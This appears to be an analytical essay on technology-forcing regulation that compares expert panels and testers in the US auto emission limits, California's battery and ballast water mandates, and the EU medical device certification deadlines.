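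Honda's CVCC engine shows how fast emission technology was changing. The engine first ignites a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, and the flame then burns a leaner mixture in the main chamber, which produces less pollution and makes a converter unnecessary. By April 1973 every Honda that EPA had tested easily met the 1975 limits, and compact prototypes had stayed within them for 50,000 miles. These results showed that cars could meet the limits, but not whether General Motors could do so by 1975. Honda reported good early results from two adapted American cars, but Ruckelshaus thought that other manufacturers would need considerably more than five years to convert their factories.

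The warnings about converters were too pessimistic. Most new American cars of the 1975 model year had them, including many sold outside California, where Ruckelshaus had expected most models not to have them. The feared production stoppages did not happen. This is strong evidence against the argument about manufacturing, but weaker evidence that carmakers could have met the original limits, because the converters only had to meet the interim ones. After further delays, the 0.41-gram limit for hydrocarbons took effect nationally with the 1980 models, and the 3.4-gram limit for carbon monoxide a year later, with waivers for some cars, so nobody found out whether the whole industry could have met both in 1975.

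The Academy's committee was less reliable in predicting which technology would win. It considered Honda's type of engine the most promising and expected cars with converters to use significantly more fuel than 1973 models. At EPA's hearings the following month, General Motors expected no loss of fuel economy, and Ruckelshaus concluded that there would be little or no loss. The minority had been right that converters might soon become more dependable. Improved converters later became standard, and Honda eventually gave up its CVCC engine. The committee's record suggests that experts who accurately assess the current state of a technology may still predict its development poorly.

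### California's battery panel

California's experts had to look further ahead. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2% of large carmakers' sales in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. Eisler (2021), in *Public policy industrial innovation and the zero emission vehicle*, points out that the rule set an environmental result without specifying the technology, but that in practice only battery-electric cars could then achieve it.

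By September 1995 the rule had become a public controversy. The Oil & Gas Journal's *California agency panel to assess vehicle battery technology* (1995) attributed this largely to utilities, which wanted to charge their customers more to promote alternative fuels. The California Air Resources Board responded by convening four independent experts, who had 30 days to meet battery and car manufacturers before presenting their findings at a public workshop in October. In its announcement, *ARB Convenes Independent Panel to Evaluate Battery Technology*, the Board's chairman promised an unbiased assessment of short-term and medium-term prospects.

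The panel concluded that new high-energy, high-power batteries could be in commercial production within five years, according to the EPRI Journal (1996), the magazine of the electric utilities' research institute. That would be around 2001, too late for the first quota but in time for the 10% quota of 2003.

In 1996 the Board dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept the one for 2003. It instead signed agreements with the major carmakers, which promised to put up to 3,750 electric cars with advanced batteries on California's roads by the end of 2000. This was a small number, since under the dropped quotas a company selling 100,000 cars a year in the state would have owed 2,000 electric ones in 1998 alone. The agreements also put much less pressure on carmakers than EPA's interim limits in 1973, which had made every carmaker use the new technology on a tenth of the national market. The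 California Air Resources Board's *1998 Zero-Emission Vehicle Biennial Program Review* (1998) described progress by carmakers, government agencies and industry groups towards bringing zero-emission cars to market.

The change was consistent with the panel's dates, but it's hard to tell how much the panel influenced it. WardsAuto's *More EVs Coming Despite California Hiatus* attributed the change to relentless lobbying by American and Japanese carmakers.

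The panel had not shown that a 2% quota was impossible. Companies could already build electric cars with lead-acid batteries, as General Motors did with its EV1. It was unclear whether enough drivers would buy cars with the short range these batteries provided, and experts on battery chemistry have no special authority on that question.

The panel's forecast was right in a narrow sense, since advanced batteries arrived roughly when it said they could. Honda and Toyota announced electric cars with nickel-metal-hydride batteries, one of the advanced types, at almost the same time as the Board dropped the quota. But advanced batteries took about two more decades to become cheap enough for the market that the mandate had imagined. A 2002 review found no breakthrough that would bring prices much below those of nickel-metal hydride. The Board rewrote the 2003 quota as well, and electric cars did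 not reach a tenth of new car sales in California until the early 2020s, with lithium-ion batteries.

### Should a technology-forcing rule yield?

If a law is meant to make companies develop something new, a finding that they don't have it yet is to be expected and is arguably no reason to change the law. The companies also control much of the evidence. If they expect poor results to lead to a delay, they have less reason to pay for research, and the poor results then support their next request for one.

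Chrysler's record gives this argument some support. In each of the three years after the Clean Air Act amendments passed, it spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. Chrysler was also the company that EPA could not count on to sell a single compliant car. Ruckelshaus said the low spending troubled him, but noted that American Motors spent a similar amount relative to its market share. Smaller companies may have less capacity for research.

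The older approach had also performed badly. In 1967 the federal health secretary complained that emission technology had developed with little direction until regulation spurred it. In 1973 the Academy's president credited the 1970 law with starting an almost worldwide effort. Even a mandate that misses its target may have useful effects. *Study of the Secondary Benefits of the ZEV Mandate* (Burke, Kurani and Kenney, 2000) looked for benefits of California's rule in patents, research consortia and new uses for advanced batteries, among other areas. The agency that wrote the mandate paid for the study, so the findings should be read with its interest in mind.

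Leventhal accepted that the 1970 law was meant to force carmakers to develop new technology, but he argued that companies and courts can fairly hold to a severe rule if it has a limited safety valve. This works only if the relief is temporary. He expected the limits to apply without exception in 1976, but that took about five years longer. Supporters of a firm deadline can reasonably blame the first delay for the later ones, although the interim limits roughly halved the pollution allowed from a new car.

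It therefore matters whether "not available" means "not yet" or "not even under pressure", and the rate of progress is some evidence of which is true. In spring 1972 only one test car had met the limits. A year later, six General Motors cars had finished 50,000 miles; three of them met the limits and two almost did. Pressure had a good chance of closing a gap that small. Electric cars in 1995 were much further from competing with petrol cars on price and range, and no deadline could guarantee a cheaper battery. An expert panel can report how wide the gap is and how fast it is closing, but whether to risk an industry on that trend is a political decision.

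### What the panels had that a hired assessor lacks

Neither panel had a carmaker as a client. The Academy's contract was with EPA, yet in 1972 its committee reached a conclusion that was awkward for EPA. In 1973 the committee undercut the carmakers' claim that they could not build cars that would pass the tests. A certifier that disappointed its customers twice in this way might lose most of them.

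The Academy also worked on a written question, although such a question can limit what a panel may consider. In 1973 its committee declined to recommend interim limits because doing so meant trading one pollutant against another, which it considered outside its task. It published its reasoning, including the minority's case against delay, so critics could compare its deterioration factor with EPA's, and the court could ask EPA to explain the difference. California's panel also had a public commission and reported at a public workshop, but it was much smaller and had a month to meet its first deadline. No law required the Board to follow the panel's findings or explain why it departed from them.

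Who chooses the experts also matters. At Senate hearings in April 1973, Senator Edmund Muskie attacked the Coordinating Research Council. Chrysler was citing the Council's research in newspaper advertisements that disputed the health basis for the limits. Seven of the Council's 18 directors came from the American Petroleum Institute, seven from the Society of Automotive Engineers and four from EPA. John Finklea, an EPA scientist, defended the Council's project groups, saying their members could work together even when they interpreted the results differently. He objected to Chrysler's use of the findings, because an average blood level of carbon monoxide below the danger mark did not show that everyone's level was below it.

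California consulted some of the same experts again. Fritz Kalhammer, who sat on the 1995 panel, reported on progress for the Board's staff in *Batteries for Electric and Hybrid Vehicles* (Kalhammer 1999). *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles* (Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur 2000) assessed performance, cost and availability, and *Status and Prospects for Zero Emissions Vehicle Technology* (Kalhammer, Kopf and colleagues 2007) reviewed the field for the Board again. An expert who has followed a technology for twelve years can recognize a promise that has been made before. But the Board could not treat any agreement between the later panels and the first as wholly independent confirmation.

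Both panels depended heavily on manufacturers' data. The Academy's committee acknowledged that its judgements relied on the information it received, and EPA found that much of the companies' 1972 data was badly documented and that few tests had been repeated. No panel could examine results from experiments that companies had chosen not to run, such as thorough trials by General Motors of the catalyst EPA preferred.

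EPA had an advantage here because it could subpoena companies and examine their raw results. This helped when Chrysler reported that up to 40% of converters had failed in its tests. EPA found that carmakers often counted any physical damage as a failure. One badly melted converter in Chrysler's submission still removed 70% of the hydrocarbons and 90% of the carbon monoxide.

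## Test facilities and California's ballast water limits

In 2006 California set limits on living organisms in ships' ballast water, but for some of these limits no laboratory had a practical way to tell whether a ship complied. When carmakers and EPA argued about what a car would emit after 50,000 miles, a laboratory could at least measure what it emitted on the day of the test. California has since postponed its ballast water limits four times, most recently to 2030.

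### Ballast water and its limits

A ship that unloads cargo takes in ballast water to stay stable, then pumps it out when it loads cargo at another port. Larvae, plankton and microbes travel with the water. The California State Lands Commission's *2014 Assessment of the Efficacy, Availability, and Environmental Impacts of Ballast Water* cites an estimate that ships move more than 7,000 species a day in ballast water. Any one species has little chance of settling in a new place, but a few have done enormous damage. Zebra mussels from the Black Sea reached the Great Lakes in the 1980s and now clog water systems and power stations there, at an estimated cost of $1 billion a year.

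People can rarely remove a species once it has spread, so governments try to stop it from arriving. Ships can swap coastal ballast water for open-ocean water during the voyage, which typically removes 70% to 99% of the organisms. They can also carry treatment systems, many of which filter the water and then use chlorine or ultraviolet light to kill the remaining organisms.

In 2004 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations' shipping agency, adopted a convention limiting the organisms in discharged water. California's Coastal Ecosystems Protection Act of 2006 went much further, as a comparison by Dobroski, Scianni and Takata (2011), in *2011 Update*, shows. (A micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre.)

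| Living organisms | International limit | California's interim limit |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than 50 micrometres, mostly tiny animals | Fewer than 10 per cubic metre | None detectable |
| 10 to 50 micrometres, mostly single-celled | Fewer than 10 per millilitre | Fewer than 0.01 per millilitre |
| All bacteria | No limit | Fewer than 10 per millilitre |
| All viruses | No limit | Fewer than 100 per millilitre |

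Both also limit three microbes that threaten human health or indicate sewage. From 2020, California would have allowed no detectable living organisms of any size. The limits came from the majority of an advisory panel that included scientists, regulators, shipping representatives and environmental groups. The California State Lands Commission's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, written after the latest postponement, calls the limits "aspirational".

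The Commission, which enforces the law, had to review the available technology before each deadline. It relied mainly on results from test facilities, which run treatment systems on land or aboard ships and count the organisms that survive.

### How much water a tester must examine

Suppose organisms are randomly spread through the water at a concentration c, and a laboratory examines a volume V. The sample will contain cV organisms on average, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−cV). If the laboratory finds none, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, any concentration that would have produced an empty sample less than 5% of the time:

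e^(−cV) = 0.05, so c ≈ 3/V

To show that water contains fewer than 10 organisms per cubic metre, the laboratory must find none in 0.3 cubic metres. In 2009 the U.S. Coast Guard proposed a limit of 0.01 organisms per cubic metre for a later phase of its own rules. To show that water meets that limit, the laboratory must find none in 300 cubic metres. American facilities typically examined about 5 cubic metres per test, according to *Efficacy of Ballast Water Treatment Systems* (Meyer, 2011), a report by a panel of EPA's Science Advisory Board. A facility would therefore need 60 such tests in a row with no survivors.

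These volumes are minimums because they assume that the laboratory examines the whole sample and misses nothing. But technicians concentrate the sample and count only part of it, and water that meets a limit may still contain some survivors. EPA's testing protocol therefore requires at least 12 cubic metres for the international limit and 12,000 for the Coast Guard's stricter one, which is more than some ships carry. Clumping makes small samples even less reliable. At one organism per cubic metre, a one-cubic-metre sample is empty 37% of the time if the organisms are randomly spread, but about 79% of the time if they are strongly clumped. Testers can largely avoid this problem by sampling continuously throughout the discharge.

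The same arithmetic applies to other searches for rare failures, including tests of AI models. In those tests, 300 independent trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

By the same formula, the objection does not rule out every stricter limit. A limit of 1 organism per cubic metre, ten times stricter than the international one, requires an empty sample of 3 cubic metres, which is less than American facilities already examined, although EPA's protocol would require at least 120. Whether anyone could verify such a limit therefore depended partly on how much precision the regulator wanted, and the panel did not reach consensus on it. A small sample can also show that a system fails a strict limit, even if it cannot show that the system passes. If a system just met a limit of 0.01 organisms per cubic metre, a one-cubic-metre sample would contain an organism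 only about once in 100 tests, so a laboratory that keeps finding organisms can conclude that the system fails.

California's limit for the larger organisms, "no detectable living organisms", had a different problem because it didn't specify how much water the tester had to examine. A laboratory that checked one litre could easily find nothing in water containing 1,000 organisms per cubic metre. The limit had no fixed meaning until somebody specified the volume, just as a demand for "full explainability" has no fixed meaning without a stated tolerance for error.

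Dobroski and colleagues, who worked for the Commission, used this vagueness to answer reviewers in the Great Lakes region and at EPA, who had concluded that testers could not verify limits stricter than the international one with much statistical confidence. They replied that the reviewers had not specifically examined California's limits, which were not directly comparable. Their advisers sensibly recommended writing a protocol for how inspectors would sample the water, but the Commission had still not adopted one in 2014.

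### Telling the living from the dead

For organisms between 10 and 50 micrometres, a laboratory can verify California's limit of 0.01 per millilitre, by the same formula, with a 300-millilitre sample that contains no living organisms of that size. The main obstacle is detecting every living cell in a sample, because many single-celled organisms do not move while a technician is watching.

Bacteria and viruses are harder to test for, because laboratories could count them but could not tell how many were alive. The California State Lands Commission's *2010 Assessment of the Efficacy, Availability and Environmental Impacts of Ballast Water* (2010) proposed using a few kinds of bacteria to represent the rest. It found no acceptable substitute for viruses and recommended going ahead with the other limits. The difficulty with viruses did not require postponing the rule on tiny animals.

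### What the reviewers found

Staff were optimistic in their 2010 review. Of 46 treatment systems, eight had shown the "potential to comply", meaning each had met the limit at least once for every type of organism staff could assess. Three had passed more than half of at least three tests. Staff recommended applying the limits to large ships built from 2012, which would not sail before 2014, and warned that waiting for complete data would "only serve to delay progress". A year later they counted ten promising systems out of 60, although none had passed every test on land.

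Passing one test is weak evidence that a system works reliably. The Science Advisory Board's panel, which reported in July 2011, asked for more evidence. It identified 51 systems but found reliable data for only nine, and concluded that five types of system could meet the international limit. It also concluded that existing methods could not verify stricter limits, and, separately, that no existing system could meet a limit 100 or 1,000 times stricter, which would take wholly new designs. The panel had direct evidence for this last conclusion, because testers had found living organisms larger than 10 micrometres in roughly 20% to 80% of trials.

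The 21 panel members included Mario Tamburri of the Maritime Environmental Resource Center (MERC), a test facility in Maryland. Stricter limits might have brought MERC more work, but MERC could not yet do that work. Accepting the panel's calculations also did not require trusting Tamburri.

The claim about what the systems could do was less secure. Laursen (2015) reported in *Scientists Correct Ballast Water Treatment Report* that six former panel members wrote to EPA in March 2015 to say that one of the report's main conclusions was wrong. They had reapplied the panel's method to the same test data and found that some types of treatment met limits at least 10 times stricter than the international one, and in some cases nearly 100 times stricter. Their finding is compatible with the sampling formula, especially for the medium-sized organisms, for which an empty 30-millilitre sample is enough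 to verify a limit 100 times stricter.

Jad Mouawad, a consultant on treatment systems, agreed that some systems had done this well on land. But ships are dirty and contaminate the treated water, and he thought even the international limit was too strict for them. King (2018) provides some support for this concern. It discussed certified systems that were not performing as expected on ships and listed poor manufacture, poor installation or operation, and overly lenient certification tests as possible reasons.

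### Four postponements

| Law | Technology review before it | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 696, Statutes of 2008 | December 2007 | 1 January 2010 for smaller new ships, instead of 2009 |
| Chapter 472, Statutes of 2013 | June 2013 | 1 January 2016 for all new ships and some existing ones |
| Later amendment to Section 71205.3 | August 2014 | 1 January 2020 for the interim limits, 2030 for the final limit |
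| Chapter 433, Statutes of 2019 | 2018 | 1 January 2030 for the interim limits, 2040 for the final limit |

The dates in the third row come from the California Public Resources Code's *Section 71205.3*.

The California State Lands Commission's conclusions changed in 2013. It examined 75 shipboard systems and found none available that met all the limits, but MarineLink's *California SLC Recommends Delay BWT Standards* noted that data on the medium-sized organisms were not sensitive enough to settle the matter. In 2014 the Commission wrote that existing data could not show whether shipboard systems met the limits. It nevertheless determined that no system meeting them was available, treating a lack of proof as a finding that the technology did not exist.

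The Commission also explained that the proof was missing because ships had to use systems approved under the international or Coast Guard limits, so manufacturers had no incentive to test against California's. Each postponement gave them even less reason to test, much as carmakers that expected a delay had less reason to pay for research.

The 2018 review again found no available technology. The California Ocean Science Trust (2020) had independent scientists examine the review, and they judged most of its analysis and conclusions pragmatic and appropriate given current technology and analytical methods. The finding may well have been right by then. But the California State Lands Commission later stated that all six of its reports had demonstrated that no technology was available, although the 2009 and 2010 reports had recommended going ahead.

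During the long wait, California had no enforceable discharge limit, which the Commission acknowledged kept the state from checking compliance and protecting its waters. The 2019 law therefore required the Commission to adopt the federal limit, which is equivalent to the international one, in the meantime. California could have done this years earlier while keeping the stricter limit as a goal. It may now never apply its own limits, because a 2018 federal law overrides state limits once new national rules take effect.

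### The option on shore

A treatment system on a ship has to be small and light, use little power, and be run by a crew that is already busy. A plant on shore can use settling tanks and fine membranes and have trained staff to run them. Reducing the larger organisms in typical ballast water to 0.01 per cubic metre means removing all but about one in 500,000. If a filter lets through one organism in 1,000, and one in 1,000 of those survives disinfection, one in a million remains. Meyer and the panel thought that some combinations of treatments used for drinking water might reach the necessary level, although nobody had tested them on ballast water. Shore plants could also ease the measurement problem, because inspectors can check a plant's filters and chemical doses instead of searching its output for rare surviving organisms.

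EPA had asked the panel only about shipboard systems. The panel still called shore treatment technically feasible and probably more reliable, and urged EPA to compare the two. Its members disagreed about the cost, partly because a ship that also visits ports without a plant would still need its own system. Andrew Cohen, a biologist on the panel, objected to the panel's account of the cost studies and did not concur with the final draft. In February 2012, 13 scientists, eight of them from the panel, also complained to EPA that its water office had consistently opposed including more information about shore treatment.

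EPA adopted the international limit anyway in its 2013 permit for ships. The Natural Resources Defense Council and three other environmental groups sued, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled largely in their favour in *NRDC v. EPA* (2015). EPA argued that no onshore plants for treating ballast water existed. The judges found this unsurprising, since nobody had required treatment before EPA's 2008 permit, and held that technology from another industry can count as "available". They also found that EPA could not cite a lack of information it had opposed gathering.

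The judges treated the measurement objection more favourably. They deferred to EPA on whether anyone could test for limits 100 or 1,000 times stricter, and accepted that the agency could not yet set limits for viruses. But they saw nothing in the record to suggest that testing for a limit two or even ten times stricter was impossible. They left the permit in force while EPA reconsidered. They did not decide whether shore treatment was better or affordable, because EPA had never done the necessary analysis.

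California's law had always allowed ballast water to be treated on shore, an option EPA had left out of its questions to the panel. In 2014 the Commission found that no suitable onshore plants existed, partly because no law required ships to use them and partly because regulators and industry had concentrated on shipboard systems. The Commission had not agreed to fund a feasibility study until 2013, seven years after the law passed.

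### Tests that an idle machine could pass

Test facilities also faced the opposite criticism, that they made passing too easy. *Failure of the Public Health Testing Program for Ballast Water Treatment Systems* (Cohen and Dobbs, 2015) examined certification tests for the microbes covered by the international limit. In 95% of the results that regulators had accepted as passes, the untreated water also met the limit. The limit for the bacterium *E. coli*, for example, is 250 per 100 millilitres, so if the test water starts with 50, the system passes even when switched off. Cohen and Dobbs wanted the protocols to require a minimum concentration of microbes in the test water.

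This criticism is serious but narrow. Old Dominion University, where Dobbs worked, pointed out that the study did not cover organisms larger than microbes, so it does not undermine the evidence that some systems removed larger organisms effectively. The criticism also concerns the protocols more than the honesty of the facilities that followed them. The protocols also did not require facilities to report failed tests, which could have made systems look more reliable than they were.

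MERC later stopped testing. The Maritime Executive's *Ballast Water Treatment System Testing Under Fire* quotes MERC's explanation that regulators lacked a standardised approach and sufficient oversight. The closures of MERC and a facility in Singapore raised wider concerns about testing, and GlobalTestNet, the facilities' trade group, issued a statement in response. MERC's criticism is credible because it came from inside the business, although a facility leaving the market has less to lose by speaking out.

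### What outsiders could check

Anyone can check the central measurement objection with simple arithmetic. The calculation uses the limit, the volume of water that laboratories examine, and an assumption, supported by laboratory experiments, about how organisms spread through the water. The result is the same whoever does the calculation, so a regulator does not have to decide whether the tester is impartial or acting for industry.

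The claim that no system could do much better than the international limit was harder to check. Three panel members had scored packages of test data, and an outsider would have needed the same data to repeat their work. Because the panel had published its scoring method and listed its documents, some of its own members were eventually able to repeat the scoring. By then almost four years had passed, and EPA and the Coast Guard had written the international limit into their rules.

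Both agencies had cited the panel when they called that limit the strictest that ballast water treatment could reliably meet. But the panel had assessed shipboard systems, using the data available in 2010, and had said that shore plants might do better. A regulator can guard against this kind of error by asking an assessor which solutions it left out, and whether an "unavailable" solution failed its tests or was never tested.

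The simplest way to meet California's limits was to keep all ballast water on board, which required no treatment technology. According to the California State Lands Commission (2013), ships did this on more than 80% of voyages to the state. Because they discharged no ballast water, they already met even the final limit of zero organisms. The dispute over feasibility concerned the remaining voyages, on which ships had to discharge water for safety or to load cargo.

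## Notified bodies and the deadlines for medical devices in Europe

Europe's notified bodies knew how to check medical devices but had too few people to do it in time, whereas California's testers had no practical method for checking some of the state's limits. The European Union passed a safety law for medical devices in 2017, partly because a notified body had failed to notice a fraud. In 2023, relying largely on figures from notified bodies, it gave some manufacturers more than four extra years to comply.

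### The implants from Poly Implant Prothèse

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants after appointing TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to audit its quality system. In 2010 the French authorities found that the company had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. The company became insolvent, so women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland instead.

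Elisabeth Schmitt, who received the implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the manufacturer's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the law required of a notified body. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court found that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps when they had evidence of a possible breach.

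This duty is weak in practice because an auditor who sees only what the manufacturer has prepared is unlikely to come across such evidence. The judges also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left national law to determine when a body that fails must compensate them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, while French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland liable to victims in 2021.

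The EU was already rewriting its rules and adopted Regulation 2017/745 (the MDR) two months after the ruling. Françoise Schlemmer, director of the notified bodies' association Team-NB, acknowledged that the old directives had been too lax and had led to scandals (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision*; the IVDR is the MDR's counterpart for diagnostic tests). The MDR required more clinical evidence and unannounced audits by notified bodies, and it put some devices in higher risk classes. Every notified body also had to apply for designation again and satisfy a team that included examiners from other countries.

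### How the bottleneck formed

The law covered devices already on sale as well as new ones. According to Team-NB's *New MDR Transition Timelines and Notified Body Capacity* (2023), notified bodies could not rely on assessments made under the old directives, so every existing device needed a new review. Some devices needed a certificate for the first time.

Fewer organisations could issue certificates under the new regulation. By December 2021, authorities had designated only 25 notified bodies, compared with 51 under the main old directive, according to Team-NB's *Notified Body position paper on MDR/IVDR Implementation* (2021). Designation took 842 days on average. Notified bodies also estimated that an assessment that once took up to 12 months now took up to 18 or even 24.

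The pandemic made the timing worse. In 2020 the EU postponed the start of the regulation by a year, to May 2021, but kept the end of the transition period in May 2024. Many manufacturers used the extra year to renew their old certificates, and most of the old certificates would expire in the first five months of 2024. Travel restrictions also delayed audits.

In May 2022, Team-NB (2022) counted 14,063 certificates that would expire in 2024 and estimated that its members could issue 6,300 a year. It concluded that its members could not replace all the expiring certificates in a year. This slightly overstates the problem, since manufacturers could apply before 2024, but even two years at that rate would have produced only 12,600 certificates.

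The estimate of 6,300 was also optimistic. It depended on there being as many notified bodies as before and on audits taking no longer, and neither was true. Team-NB's members added about 5,700 certificates for devices and diagnostic tests combined in 2024, their most productive year up to 2025. An association looking for an excuse would probably have chosen more pessimistic assumptions.

### What each side told the Commission

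In April 2022 the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe surveyed 475 companies for the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a group of national authorities chaired by the Commission. MedTech Europe (2022) reported that certification typically took 13 to 18 months, about twice as long as before, and that 70% of applications were still under review. Among small and medium-sized companies, 15% had no notified body and another 15% had one that was not yet designated under the new law. Companies complained that notified bodies were unpredictable, responded slowly and interpreted the same requirements differently. More than half planned to drop some of their products.

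The survey also shows that manufacturers were late. Large companies had applied for 57% of the quality-system certificates they expected to need by May 2024, and for 48% of the reviews of their technical files. Smaller companies had applied for 25% and 30%. MedTech Europe suggested that smaller companies lagged partly because they had trouble accessing notified bodies. But nearly all the large companies already had a designated body, and they still had not submitted about half of their applications.

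Team-NB's emphasis changed over time. In December 2021 it warned of an "extreme bottleneck" and wrote mainly about its members' limited capacity. Its survey for that year found that manufacturers had not yet applied to replace about three-quarters of the old certificates. By August 2023 it called criticism of its members' capacity unjustified and stressed that some had gone unused while manufacturers delayed. It also blamed regulators for issuing more than 80 guidance documents, some of them late, that notified bodies had to study and teach to their staff.

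The warning about a bottleneck and the complaint about unused capacity can both be true, because a notified body cannot use reviewers' idle hours from 2021 to handle applications in 2024. If manufacturers all apply near the deadline, it can have too little work one year and far too much the next.

Team-NB's evidence on incomplete files is weaker. In 2022 it reported that three-quarters of notified bodies considered at least half of the files they received incomplete. In 2026 it reported that 65% of files lacked half of the necessary information. Team-NB presents these as one series, although they are different measures. Manufacturers could also reply that it is hard to submit a complete file when notified bodies disagree about what it should contain. The regulators could have examined a sample of rejected files themselves, but the MDCG relied on notified bodies' reports when it concluded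 that most applications were incomplete.

In August 2022, MDCG's *Transition to the MDR and IVDR* (2022) attributed the problem to "multiple causes" and listed 19 measures, such as partly remote audits and the reuse of evidence from earlier assessments. It also supported postponing the first full re-examination of notified bodies from three years after designation to as many as five. The postponement freed staff to review devices but loosened the supervision of notified bodies, which the law was meant to tighten. The minutes of the European Commission's *Meeting of the Medical Devices Coordination Group (MDCG)* (2022) record that several members thought the measures would not be enough and wanted a back-up plan that might include legislation.

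### The extension of 2023

In January 2023, the Commission proposed extending the May 2024 deadline. Notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new law and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). About 21,400 old certificates would expire between January 2023 and the deadline. Notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then, and thought they could replace all the old ones by December 2027.

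The Commission blamed both notified bodies' insufficient capacity and manufacturers' lack of preparation, and its figures suggest that either problem alone would have caused the deadline to be missed. Assuming each old certificate needed one new one, more than 13,000 would still have lacked a replacement if notified bodies had approved every application they had received by October 2022. More than 14,000 would have lacked one if every manufacturer had applied on time but notified bodies had issued only the 7,000 certificates they forecast. By early 2023 it was also too late for most manufacturers to catch up, because a review typically took 13 to 18 months.

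Because the proposal was urgent, the Commission did no impact assessment or broad public consultation, which made the notified bodies' figures especially important. Their forecast of 7,000 certificates by May 2024 turned out to be reasonable. Team-NB's members had issued 4,873 certificates by the end of 2023 and 9,683 by the end of 2024, which suggests roughly 6,900 by May 2024. Since these members issue about four-fifths of all certificates, the true total was probably somewhat above the forecast. The extension may have slowed the work, so these figures don't fully test the forecast, but notified bodies would have had to work about three times as fast to replace all the old certificates.

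The EU adopted the extension as Regulation 2023/607 in March 2023. It set later deadlines for devices with less risk:

| Devices | New deadline |
|---|---|
| Custom-made implants in class III, the highest risk class | 26 May 2026 |
| Other class III devices and most class IIb implants | 31 December 2027 |
| Other class IIb devices, class IIa devices, and class I devices that are sterile, take measurements or are reusable surgical instruments | 31 December 2028 |

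To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign a contract with one by 26 September 2024. The device also had to be safe, and the Commission left the law's safety requirements unchanged.

The deadline for most high-risk devices matched the date notified bodies had given, and most other devices got a year longer. The conditions also resembled Team-NB's December 2021 proposal to tolerate expired certificates as long as a notified body had accepted an application for a new one. Such a condition discourages manufacturers from waiting, but it also guarantees business for notified bodies.

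### Applications after the extension

The regulators' surveys don't show the drop in applications that Team-NB complained about in August 2023, which it said had occurred since drafts of the extension began to circulate in late 2022. According to MDCG's *Notice to manufacturers and notified bodies to ensure timely compliance* (2023), total applications rose from 8,120 in October 2022 to 10,818 in March 2023 and 13,177 in June. New applications averaged about 320 a month in the half-year before October, about 540 a month from October to March, and nearly 800 a month from March to June. Newly designated bodies may account for some of the increase.

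Team-NB (2026) published longer-term figures for its members. The table shows how much their totals grew each year under the 2017 regulation and how many full-time-equivalent employees they had for assessments.

| Year | Members designated | New applications | New certificates | Assessment staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25 | 4,949 | 1,547 | 2,655 |
| 2023 | 32 | 4,924 | 2,434 | 2,881 |
| 2024 | 39 | 6,396 | 4,810 | 3,631 |
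| 2025 | 41 | 5,043 | 4,270 | 3,358 |

The number of new applications was almost the same in 2023 as in 2022, but more notified bodies shared them, so many individual bodies may well have received fewer. Applications increased in 2024, the year in which manufacturers had to apply to qualify for the extension. But Al-Faruque (2024) reported in *Notified bodies concerned with lack of MDR/IVDR applications as deadlines approach* that capacity had grown significantly and that some manufacturers still had not moved their products to the new rules.

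In 2025 notified bodies cut their assessment staff by 8% and their subcontractors by 21%. Team-NB said the bodies had too many people because manufacturers were suspending applications while waiting for the EU to revise the law again. Training a replacement takes 12 to 18 months, so these cuts could cause another bottleneck if the work returns.

How many assessors notified bodies employ depends partly on whether people expect the deadline to hold. Notified bodies hired many more assessors after the 2023 extension, which set a fixed date for applications, but cut staff when manufacturers began to expect easier rules at some uncertain date. A regulator that postpones a rule because there are too few assessors should therefore give companies a reason to keep applying, or the bodies that employ assessors will have no reason to hire.

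Extensions can also encourage requests for more. BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), a position paper from Germany's medical technology association, cited the repeated deadline extensions under the device rules when it asked for at least 24 more months to comply with the AI Act.

Team-NB claimed that its members had more than enough staff, yet by the end of 2025 they had received about 26,000 applications and issued only about 14,000 certificates. At that year's pace, the remaining 12,000 would take almost three years. But the 12,000 include applications that manufacturers withdrew or notified bodies refused, and many others are waiting for the manufacturer to send more information. Instituto Pedro Nunes' *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* summarises a Commission survey, also based on figures from notified bodies, in which manufacturers accounted for 58% of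 the processing time and notified bodies for 42%.

MedTech Europe's warning about product losses also had some basis. A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the complexity of the rules (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*). The extension gave companies more time but did not make certification simpler or cheaper.

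### The proposal of December 2025

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to change the requirements themselves. Some software and reusable surgical instruments would move to lower risk classes and no longer need a notified body, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). Certificates would no longer expire after five years, according to Bristows' *European Commission proposes dramatic simplification overhaul*, but notified bodies would still review them periodically. Notified bodies would also have to give small manufacturers a discount.

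Taylor reported that MedTech Europe broadly supported the proposed changes to the rules for diagnostic tests. Team-NB supported digital documents and earlier discussions between manufacturers and regulators, but objected to much of the rest. Its *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026) warned that fewer audits and less sampling of technical files could reduce oversight below the level of the old directives, under which TÜV Rheinland had certified Poly Implant Prothèse.

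In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV companies, accused the Commission of abandoning the precautionary principle, partly because the proposal would largely end unannounced audits. In the Schmitt case, TÜV Rheinland, a member of the association now defending these audits, had escaped any general duty to carry them out.

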